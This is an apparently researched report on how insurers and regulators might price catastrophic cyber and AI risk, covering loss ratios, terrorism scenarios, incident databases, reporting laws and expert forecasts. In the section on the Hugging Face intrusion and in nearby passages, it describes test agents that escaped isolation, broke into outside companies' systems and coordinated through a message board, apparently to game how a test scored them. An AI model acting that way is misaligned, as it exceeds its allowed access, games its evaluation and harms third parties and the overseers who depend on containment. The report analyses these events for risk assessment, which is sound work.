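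By 2025 loss ratios and premiums had returned to pre-pandemic levels. The largest recent test came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Insured losses were between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large increase in premiums. If American cyber insurers had borne all of these losses, their loss ratio for the year would have risen by between 8 and 31 percentage points. They could have absorbed this, but the event was also fairly mild, since CrowdStrike was trying to fix the problem rather than make it worse.

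A return to normal loss ratios shows that insurers can correct their prices, which is easier than predicting losses. Suppose an insurer aims for a loss ratio of 45% and sets premiums using claims that are two years old. If claim costs grow by 40% a year, its actual loss ratio will be 45% × 1.4², or 88%. Once costs stop growing, premiums catch up within two years and the ratio falls back to 45%. Because most cyber policies last only a year, this feedback works well for frequent losses, but it would work badly for an attack that cost six years of premiums in a week.

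### Good loss ratios with a wrong tail

Trout also looked at specialist insurers that cover the largest and most complex cyber risks. From 2015 to 2017, only about 5% of them had loss ratios above 100%. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely had ratios much above 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. He concludes that pricing works for the market as a whole, but adds that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes account for part of the profit.

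That qualification matters a great deal. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in cyber premiums and pays $45 million in ordinary claims. A rare attack on software that all its customers use would cost them $1 billion, and experts disagree about whether its yearly rate is 1% or 4%. The insurer could sell full cover, limit its total payment for such an attack to $50 million, or exclude it:

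| Cover for the rare attack | Loss ratio without the attack | Loss ratio with one attack | Average if the rate is 1% | Average if the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45% | 1,045% | 55% | 85% |
| Up to $50 million | 45% | 95% | 45.5% | 47% |
| None | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

With the $50 million limit, the insurer does well whichever expert is right, so it has little reason to find out which one is. Its customers have a much stronger reason, because they bear an average loss of $9.5 million a year at the lower rate and $38 million at the higher one. With full cover, the insurer would also have reason to find out, but even at the higher rate it would have a 67% chance of going ten years without an attack, and its loss ratio would be 45% in each of those years.

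The actual market has a similar gap between premiums and possible losses. The $4.79 billion of American premiums in 2024 supported policies with total limits of $1.94 trillion, or about 25 cents of premium for each $100 of cover. An attack that led insurers to pay 1% of those limits would cost about four years of premiums. Trout lists a 2023 estimate by the cyber insurer Coalition that puts the 250-year insured loss in the US at $30 billion, over six years of premiums at the 2024 level.

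Cyber models estimate losses by simulating thousands of attacks, including cloud failures, data thefts and ransomware outbreaks, and calculating what each would cost under different kinds of cover. A $30 billion loss with a yearly chance of 0.4% adds only $120 million to the expected yearly loss, or 2.5% of premiums. Leaving it out would barely change an insurer's average loss ratio, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive the event.

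An insurer can also do well overall while mispricing individual customers. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers can't price the risk of individual firms. Trout accepts that the industry's loss ratio is little evidence on this point, so the two views are compatible. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 5% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. Ignoring expenses, it breaks even if it charges everyone $30,000 a year. The safe firms then pay three times their expected loss, and the risky ones pay 60% of theirs. If half the safe firms cancel, the insurer has to raise the price to about $36,700, which gives the remaining safe firms another reason to leave.

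Claims could help fix these individual prices. An insurer with thousands of customers can check whether firms with better backups or stricter passwords have fewer ordinary losses, as long as it records those details and criminals don't change their methods too quickly.

### A caesium bomb in Atlanta

An insurer without claims data can at least estimate what a particular disaster would cost. The US Treasury has required such estimates from many insurers since 2017 to find out how its terrorism backstop would work. The Treasury has used a new scenario each year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

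In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb explodes at a street corner in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal. The wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer had to find its policies in the affected area and estimate what it would pay for property damage, lost business and medical care for workers.

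The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives the insurers' answers. The larger American insurers expected to pay for $3.6 billion of losses, and certain foreign insurers for $0.7 billion. Captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks, expected to pay the most, $5.8 billion. Smaller insurers didn't have to answer, and the Treasury left out liability claims because they were too hard to predict.

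Under the backstop, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a yearly cap of $100 billion for the whole programme. In these scenarios, it would later recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies. In the Atlanta scenario, the government would pay about $4.5 billion, nearly all of it to captives, because they collect small premiums and so have small deductibles. The larger insurers would get nothing because their losses would stay within their deductibles.

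The results of the last four scenarios vary widely:

| Scenario | Total insured loss | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (2023) | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Atlanta (2024) | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Newark (2025) | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Ashburn (2026) | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The Ashburn scenario combined a physical and a cyber attack on data centres in Virginia. Property damage and injuries to workers came to only about $1.6 billion. Nearly $13 billion in losses came from cyber policies, whose holders could be far from Virginia but depended on the same cloud services. This was the only one of the four scenarios in which even the larger insurers would need government money. An insurer could learn from this exercise that it had sold too much cover to customers with the same point of failure, and correct this before an attack.

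However, these are estimates of the loss if the attack occurred. The Treasury didn't ask how likely the attack was, so an insurer can't use the answers alone to set a premium. Nobody can compare the estimates with claims either, unless the attack happens.

### The dark speculation model

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose making such exercises routine for risks from advanced AI and adding the missing probabilities. They divide events into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Events can move towards being observed but never back, because the model assumes that nobody forgets.

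In each round, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with the people or machines involved and the steps that lead to the loss. A separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly rate λ and average loss L. An agency adds the result to the running total, publishes it with the story and commissions another story. Its total, called the process-knowable risk estimate, is

(sum of λL over observed kinds of event) + (sum of λL over imagined kinds of event)

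Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate. That analyst sees all the observed events but notices each imagined kind only with probability π, so the estimate is lower on average by (1 − π)λL for each imagined kind. This formula is the main result, along with a similar one for the variance, where the missing amount depends on the square of the loss. They also show that the advantage of speculating is largest in the early rounds if other analysts gradually get better at noticing such risks themselves.

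The proof doesn't show that speculation brings the estimate closer to the truth. It measures the ordinary analyst's "bias" against the speculators' own estimate, so the bias grows if the underwriters exaggerate. In the three-event example, suppose the two smaller kinds of event have been observed, the billion-dollar event is only imagined, and the ordinary analyst notices it with a probability of 25%. If its true rate is 0.004, the true expected loss is $7 million a year:

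| Underwriters' rate | Estimate with speculation | Average estimate without | "Bias" of the ordinary analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $5 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 0.004 | $7 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| 0.008 | $11 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| 0.04 | $43 million | $13 million | $30 million |

In the last two rows, the analyst who didn't speculate is closer to the truth on average, although the model assigns that analyst the largest biases. More generally, speculation brings the expected loss closer to the truth only if the underwriters' estimate of λL is less than 2/(1 + π) times the true value. This limit is 1.6 times the true value in the example and can never be more than twice. Estimates that are too low always help, because they replace part of what was missing.

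This condition is hard to meet for a catastrophe that has never happened, since experts on reactors and hurricanes have disagreed by much more. An insurer might still prefer the speculators' estimate if ruin is far worse than charging too much. But Carpenter and colleagues go too far when they say that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. They consider errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero, which excludes bias.

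The paper discusses anxiety separately. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, the process can push the estimate high enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology. If only the writers are anxious, sceptical underwriters can give a terrifying story a very low rate, which is why the proposal keeps the two groups apart. This argument assumes that underwriters become more sceptical as the stories get more extreme. That may be true of some underwriters, but the paper does not test it.

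Other assumptions are easier to relax. The model treats catastrophes as independent, though one successful attack may inspire others. Carpenter and colleagues say the model could be changed to allow for this. It also assumes that expected losses are finite, which is disputed even for ordinary cyber attacks. And it leaves out events nobody has imagined, so people who have worked through a hundred scenarios could become overconfident that they have covered everything.

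Some benefits of a detailed scenario don't depend on its probability. It can reveal a step at which someone could prevent the disaster, such as the theft of the caesium. A hospital can lock up its caesium without knowing whether the yearly chance of the bomb is one in a thousand or one in a million. But publishing the scenario may also help an attacker, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private so that an AI system acting against its operators couldn't learn what they are prepared for.

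### Do vivid scenarios inflate probabilities?

Adding details to a story can only make it less likely, because every detail has to be true. But details make a story easier to imagine, and people may mistake that ease for probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though the event it was asked about is a special case of the first.

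In 1993, Eric Johnson and colleagues found a similar effect for insurance. One group of people was willing to pay about $14 for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism, while another group was willing to pay about $12 for insurance that covered death from any cause. The second policy covers everything the first does, so it should be worth at least as much.

These experiments give good reason to expect underwriters to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. They don't show how large the error would be in practice, because the participants gave quick answers to short questions. Underwriters with weeks to study a scenario might notice how many separate things have to go wrong. A vivid scenario could also correct an underestimate. If someone in 2000 had made insurers work through an attack on the scale of 11 September, they might have stopped providing terrorism cover for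 free.

An agency could test for inflated estimates without waiting for a disaster. Suppose it asks one group of underwriters how often someone will explode a radioactive bomb in any American city, and they say once in 500 years, a rate of 0.002 a year. It then gives each of fifty other groups a detailed scenario like the one in Atlanta, but set in a different city, and asks how often someone will explode any radioactive bomb there. If each group says once in 1,000 years, the fifty rates add up to 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years. That is 25 times the first group's rate for the whole country, so at least one answer must be wrong. The agency still wouldn't know which, but it could ask the groups to reconcile their answers before anyone used them to set a premium.

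## What incidents and expert estimates say about catastrophic AI harm

An insurer pricing a scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe would want to know what harm AI systems have already caused. *Understanding AI risk*, a study by Martin Eling, who also worked on the cyber loss data described earlier, examines four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he estimated that the number of cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Five years of growth at those rates would multiply the yearly number of cases by 3.7 to 11.

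Eling warns against reading these figures as actuarial loss estimates. The number of cases also rises when more people use AI, when reporting habits change, and when a database adds sources.

### What the databases leave out

The number of incidents in a database is roughly

amount of AI use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

Only the second factor describes how dangerous AI systems are, and the databases don't measure the other two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, summarised in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). The count rose by 48% in 2025. Business spending on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) grew by more than 300% that year, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).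 If use grew as fast as spending and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, incidents per unit of use fell by more than 60%.

This conclusion is shaky because business spending misses much of the use that causes incidents. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57% of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, and company budgets don't include a fraudster's use of AI. Trout and colleagues build their own index of incidents relative to usage and discuss biases in both the incident counts and the measure of usage.

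The databases also contain little information about how much incidents cost. A fake video of a politician and a fatal car crash may each count as one incident. Analysts at Verisk judged that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 could have had some effect on insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026), but an insurer also needs to know how large the effect was. Without loss amounts, nobody can estimate the tail index of AI losses, even as roughly as Eling and colleagues did for cyber losses.

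Insurance claims record the size of a loss, but there are few AI-related claims so far. Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including claims over accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. It thinks such cases could cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total. Allianz also warns that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify, and that insurers may record the loss under cyber, product liability or crime insurance. An insurer that doesn't mark those claims as AI-related can't use them later to correct a model of AI risk.

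Unreported incidents are even harder to count. Analysts sometimes estimate them from the overlap between two databases. Suppose one database contains 300 incidents, another contains 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 1,000, and 560 are in neither database. But this assumes that incidents enter the two databases independently. If both are compiled from the same news reports, they will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that companies keep secret, because these have no chance of appearing in either database.

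Secrecy matters most for incidents inside AI companies. Only 2% of the incidents in the earlier version of MIT's tracker happened before the AI system was released. That may be because released systems do more harm, or because outsiders rarely see what happens during testing.

### What the reporting laws have produced

Laws that make companies report incidents could fill some of these gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating insurance risk among the uses for such reports.

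California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

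California's AI disclosure law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The same condition applies when someone steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. National Law Review mentions one further category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

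In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the intrusion didn't meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but after the intrusion it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

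A law of this kind will produce reports of accidents but few of near misses. Analysts could study near misses at American reactors because plant operators had filed thousands of reports, nearly all on events that harmed nobody. If operators had reported only deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, the analysts would have had almost nothing to assess.

California may learn more from another part of the law, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public will see less, since the state plans to publish anonymised, aggregated reports on critical incidents once a year, starting in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and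 colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting by frontier developers (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. OpenAI had already notified the Commission of the Hugging Face intrusion in July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras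 su incidente cibernético* (2026).

OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki for software developers. Between May and July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used the wiki as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

A third incident shows how much disclosure still depends on the company. In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, OpenAI confirmed its agents' part only months later and said they had been gathering public information and doing harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal incident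 report with the Commission, and adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, think the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

An insurer can't yet use any of this to set a rate. Companies are deciding case by case what to report, and the Commission has declined to give details of what OpenAI told it in July.

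### The Hugging Face intrusion as a near miss

OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous actions so it could test the upper limit of its models' hacking abilities. It ran the test in an isolated environment, but the agents reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

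The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* borrows aviation's distinction between an accident, which causes deaths or substantial damage, and an incident, which substantially increases the risk of an accident. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe would count the Hugging Face intrusion as a near miss, even though it was a real loss for the company.

The first lesson for a risk model is that isolation fails more often than a designer might hope. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Counting RubyGems and the German wiki, at least six outside organisations were affected in 2026. We can't calculate a failure rate, however, because the companies haven't said how many comparable tests they ran. Six failures would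 be 6% of 100 tests but 0.06% of 10,000.

Agents also don't fail independently. Suppose a modeller assumes that each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack. If they decide independently, about 12 will join, and the chance that 700 will is practically zero. But these agents were in contact, so their choices could spread. If the correlation between agents is 0.5, the formula used earlier for correlated regions treats 1,200 agents as equivalent to about two independent ones. A modeller should therefore count the intrusion as one event, just as WannaCry counts as one event even though it affected 150 countries.

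METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and investigated the intrusion, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. Mission Local describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good test result and were not trying to harm Hugging Face. A catalog of AI disasters that includes only those caused by criminals and hostile states would leave out this kind of event.

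The investigations also give modellers some idea of how quickly people notice an attack. This one took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. A modeller who assumes that developers will recognise and stop such an attack within hours needs to include at least one scenario in which they take a week.

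None of this is enough to estimate the chance that the next escape will end in catastrophe, because the record is very short, with six affected organisations and no catastrophe. Even if the six cases were independent, a 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per case would be 39%. Hardly anybody believes the chance is that high, but a lower estimate has to be justified by something other than the count.

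An analyst would have to follow the precursor method and score each event. Suppose a panel thinks that after such an escape there is a 5% chance that the agents will target a system whose failure could cost $1 billion, a 10% chance that they will get in, and a 20% chance that nobody will stop them in time. The score is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.001. At four escapes a year, a billion-dollar loss would happen about once in 250 years. If each chance is really three times as high, the score is 0.027 and the loss would happen about once in nine years.

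Reactor engineers could at least test the pump. AI developers can also test part of the chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe, for example by giving agents access to simulated power stations and counting how often the agents attack them. But a simulation won't show how long operators would take to restore a real electricity grid, or what the outage would cost.

The score also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI has good reason to fix the faults that led to the escape, which should make a repeat less likely. But Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete by themselves is doubling about every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. The next agents to escape may be able to do far more damage.

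### From capability tests to expected harm

Incidents and near misses describe AI systems that already exist, but a developer can test a new system before releasing it. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has tried to turn such test results into estimates of harm. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method for cyber crime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models for different kinds of attack. In simplified form, the expected yearly harm in each is

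number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first step is to estimate these quantities without help from AI. The researchers estimate the chance of success by breaking the attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

The second step is to ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on a test. SaferAI uses Cybench, which consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software for which companies had paid rewards. Human experts gave estimates in a Delphi study. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which let them collect many more estimates.

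In the last step, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of harm for each test score. Barrett and colleagues found that AI helped attackers across their models by making attacks faster and more effective and letting attackers reach more targets. The main source of the increase in harm varied by type of attack.

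In an invented example, 100 criminals each attack ten small firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. Experts then judge that a new AI system would raise the number of criminals by 20%, the attacks per criminal by 50%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 20%. No increase is larger than 50%, but together they multiply the expected harm by 3.24, to $162 million a year.

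The uncertainty multiplies as well. Suppose each of the four new values has a 90% range of a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the range for the total is a factor of four in either direction, or about $40 million to $650 million. If all four errors have the same cause, such as experts misjudging how useful AI is to criminals in general, they won't cancel, and the range widens to a factor of 16 in either direction, or $10 million to $2.6 billion.

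This also changes the expected harm, because an error upward adds more than an error downward by the same factor takes away. If the ranges follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected harm is about $230 million with independent errors and about $670 million with shared ones, even though the experts' answers to the individual questions are the same. An analyst who simulates each quantity separately in effect assumes independent errors, and could understate the expected harm by a factor of three.

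Using language models to simulate experts makes shared errors more likely, because a hundred answers from the same model all come from one set of training data. The answers are useful for finding out how the result changes when an assumption changes. Counting them as a hundred independent opinions would repeat the mistake of treating four hurricane scientists' judgements as 1,800 years of records.

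For common crimes, insurance claims could correct this kind of model. If it predicts that a new AI system will double successful attacks on small firms, cyber insurers should see the increase within a year or two, although they would have to separate it from other changes in crime. Analysts could also base seed questions for the experts on last year's crime figures. But there is much less data for checking predictions about an attack that shuts down a national payment system. A test also stops helping once AI systems can solve everything in it, because their scores can't rise any further.

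### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Estimates of biological risk depend almost entirely on experts because there are no ordinary losses to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The results appeared in 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

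The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. It fell to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genes.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, which had helped develop the test, found that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a yearly risk of 1.5%, or about once in 67 years instead of once in 333.

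If we checked this by watching for epidemics, and the rates differed by 1.2 percentage points a year, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

Another reason for caution about the 1.5% is that the experts expected this ability to arrive much later, so they may have imagined it in a system that was also better at everything else. If AI can pass the test without being much use in a laboratory, their conditional estimate should have been lower. But experts who misjudge how soon an ability will arrive could also have misjudged how much harm it can do, in either direction.

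*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a randomised trial led by the research organisation Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on steps in laboratory work with viruses. Half could use the internet and AI models, and the others could use only the internet.

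Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, which was just short of the usual threshold for significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

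The trial found no significant uplift, but it couldn't rule out a fairly large one. Only nine people completed the sequence, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of completion rates. That range includes a large reduction and nearly a tripling, but it excludes a fivefold increase, the size of the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% in the experts' forecast.

But the two fives measure different things. The forecast covers everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists, who may be better than novices at spotting wrong answers and using correct ones. It also covers planning and obtaining materials, which the trial left out. The AI models in the trial are also now more than a year old. The result is good evidence that high scores on a written test overstated how much those models helped beginners in the lab, but weaker evidence about the risk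 from today's models.

### The record of the existential-risk tournament

Perhaps people who forecast AI progress well also deserve more trust about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some data on this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast both near-term events and disasters up to the year 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

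By 2025 many of the near-term questions had answers, and the institute checked the forecasts against them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI's performance in tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year.

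The experts, who were the more worried group, did better on the AI questions. All four questions depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one question than to four. For a single question, the odds favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which is only a modest reason to prefer them. If the four questions were independent and each resembled the average, the odds would be about 41 to 1.

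Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear relationship between a person's accuracy on near-term questions and their forecasts of existential risk, so a group of the most accurate forecasters would still include both optimists and pessimists.

Even a clear difference on AI progress would settle only part of the disagreement. A forecast of catastrophe multiplies the chance that very advanced AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic puts these chances at 40% and 1%, for a total of 0.4%, and a worried expert puts them at 90% and 3.3%, for a total of 3%. If the sceptic sees fast progress and raises the 40% to 90%, the sceptic's total rises only to 0.9%. Most of the gap comes from their different estimates of whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, and benchmark results provide hardly any evidence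 about that.

Studying the disagreement directly leads to a similar conclusion. In a project published in 2024, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.1%, and the worried group's was about 20%. The two groups expected the answer to the best question they found to close only about a twentieth of that gap.

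So near-term accuracy is useful for deciding whose AI timelines to believe. Anyone who expected AI to reach gold-medal level in mathematics in the 2030s should probably shorten their other AI timelines, and an insurer should be wary of a scenario whose estimated rate assumes AI will stay weak for another decade. For the chance of catastrophe given advanced AI, a good near-term record is mainly useful for screening forecasters, as seed questions are for other rare events.

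### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests human forecasters and AI systems, including language models, on the same events. The events haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have seen the answers in training. In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system had 0.101, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on the ordinary Brier scale. The institute extrapolated the trend and projected that AI systems would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

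An AI forecaster can answer thousands of seed questions, which gives it an advantage over a human expert in forecasting rare events. Ten questions are too few to show whether a forecaster's 99.6% quantiles are right. With 1,000 independent questions, a calibrated forecaster should see about four true answers above those quantiles, and one who underestimates the tail by a factor of two should see about eight. Seeing eight would favour twofold underestimation over calibration by nearly 5 to 1. With 10,000 questions, the expected numbers are 40 and 80, which would be easy to tell apart.

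Finding 10,000 suitable questions is the difficult part, because their answers have to be new to the AI system and many of them will share a cause, such as a financial crisis that pushes thousands of prices outside their ranges at once. A developer that replaces its model every few months would also have to repeat the test each time, because the new model may be less well calibrated.

A system that passed would have shown it can judge extremes in areas such as rainfall, prices and insurance claims, where there are thousands of outcomes every year. That would be better evidence than most human experts can offer. But it would still have only the same handful of incidents as everyone else to estimate the chance that escaped agents cause a billion-dollar loss. Many of the arguments in its training data also come from the experts who disagree.

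## How insurers and governments act without a loss record for AI

An insurer that has to price AI risk before a longer loss record or better forecasts are available can charge extra for the uncertainty, sell a little cover and wait for claims, exclude AI from its policies, or leave the market. Insurers are already doing some of each, and their choices affect how much they will later learn about the risk.

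### Charging extra for uncertainty

Insurers tend to ask for higher premiums when they are unsure of a probability, even if their best estimate stays the same. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993), Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers what they would charge when the chance of a loss was well established and when it was ambiguous. All three groups wanted more in the ambiguous case, and fear of insolvency seemed to influence their answers. Because this was a survey, it doesn't show what insurers would charge when competing for a customer.

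The extra charge can be reasonable. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million after a loss, and each has a 3% chance of a loss. The insurer expects to pay $30 million, with a standard deviation of about $5 million. Now suppose the insurer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and is the same for every policy. It still expects to pay $30 million, but the standard deviation rises to about $21 million because an error in the probability affects all the policies. The insurer therefore needs more capital, which its customers have to pay for.

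The insurer in this example should soon learn from claims which estimate is right, since it will see either about 10 losses or about 50 in the first year. It would then have no reason to keep charging extra for ambiguity. With a single rare catastrophe, experts could disagree for decades, and the insurer could keep charging extra for just as long.

Competition can push early prices down. Trout expects some insurers to underprice new AI cover to win customers and collect loss data before their rivals. A low price for AI cover is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

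### Small limits and simulated tests

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling policies with low limits and many exclusions, then expanding coverage as claims come in. Cyber insurers started this way in the late 1990s. In a 2026 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Gregory Allen estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

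AI insurance is at the same early stage. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. CSIS gives the same maximum for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and $25 million for Armilla, another specialist. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but can't get it.

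Waiting for claims may work less well for AI than it did for cyber attacks. Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents are changing so fast that models based on past losses will always lag behind. AI losses also vary enormously. CSIS lists an Air Canada chatbot error that cost 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and the Anthropic settlement. These four average about $409 million, or $45 million without the settlement. An insurer with only a few claims could easily arrive at either average.

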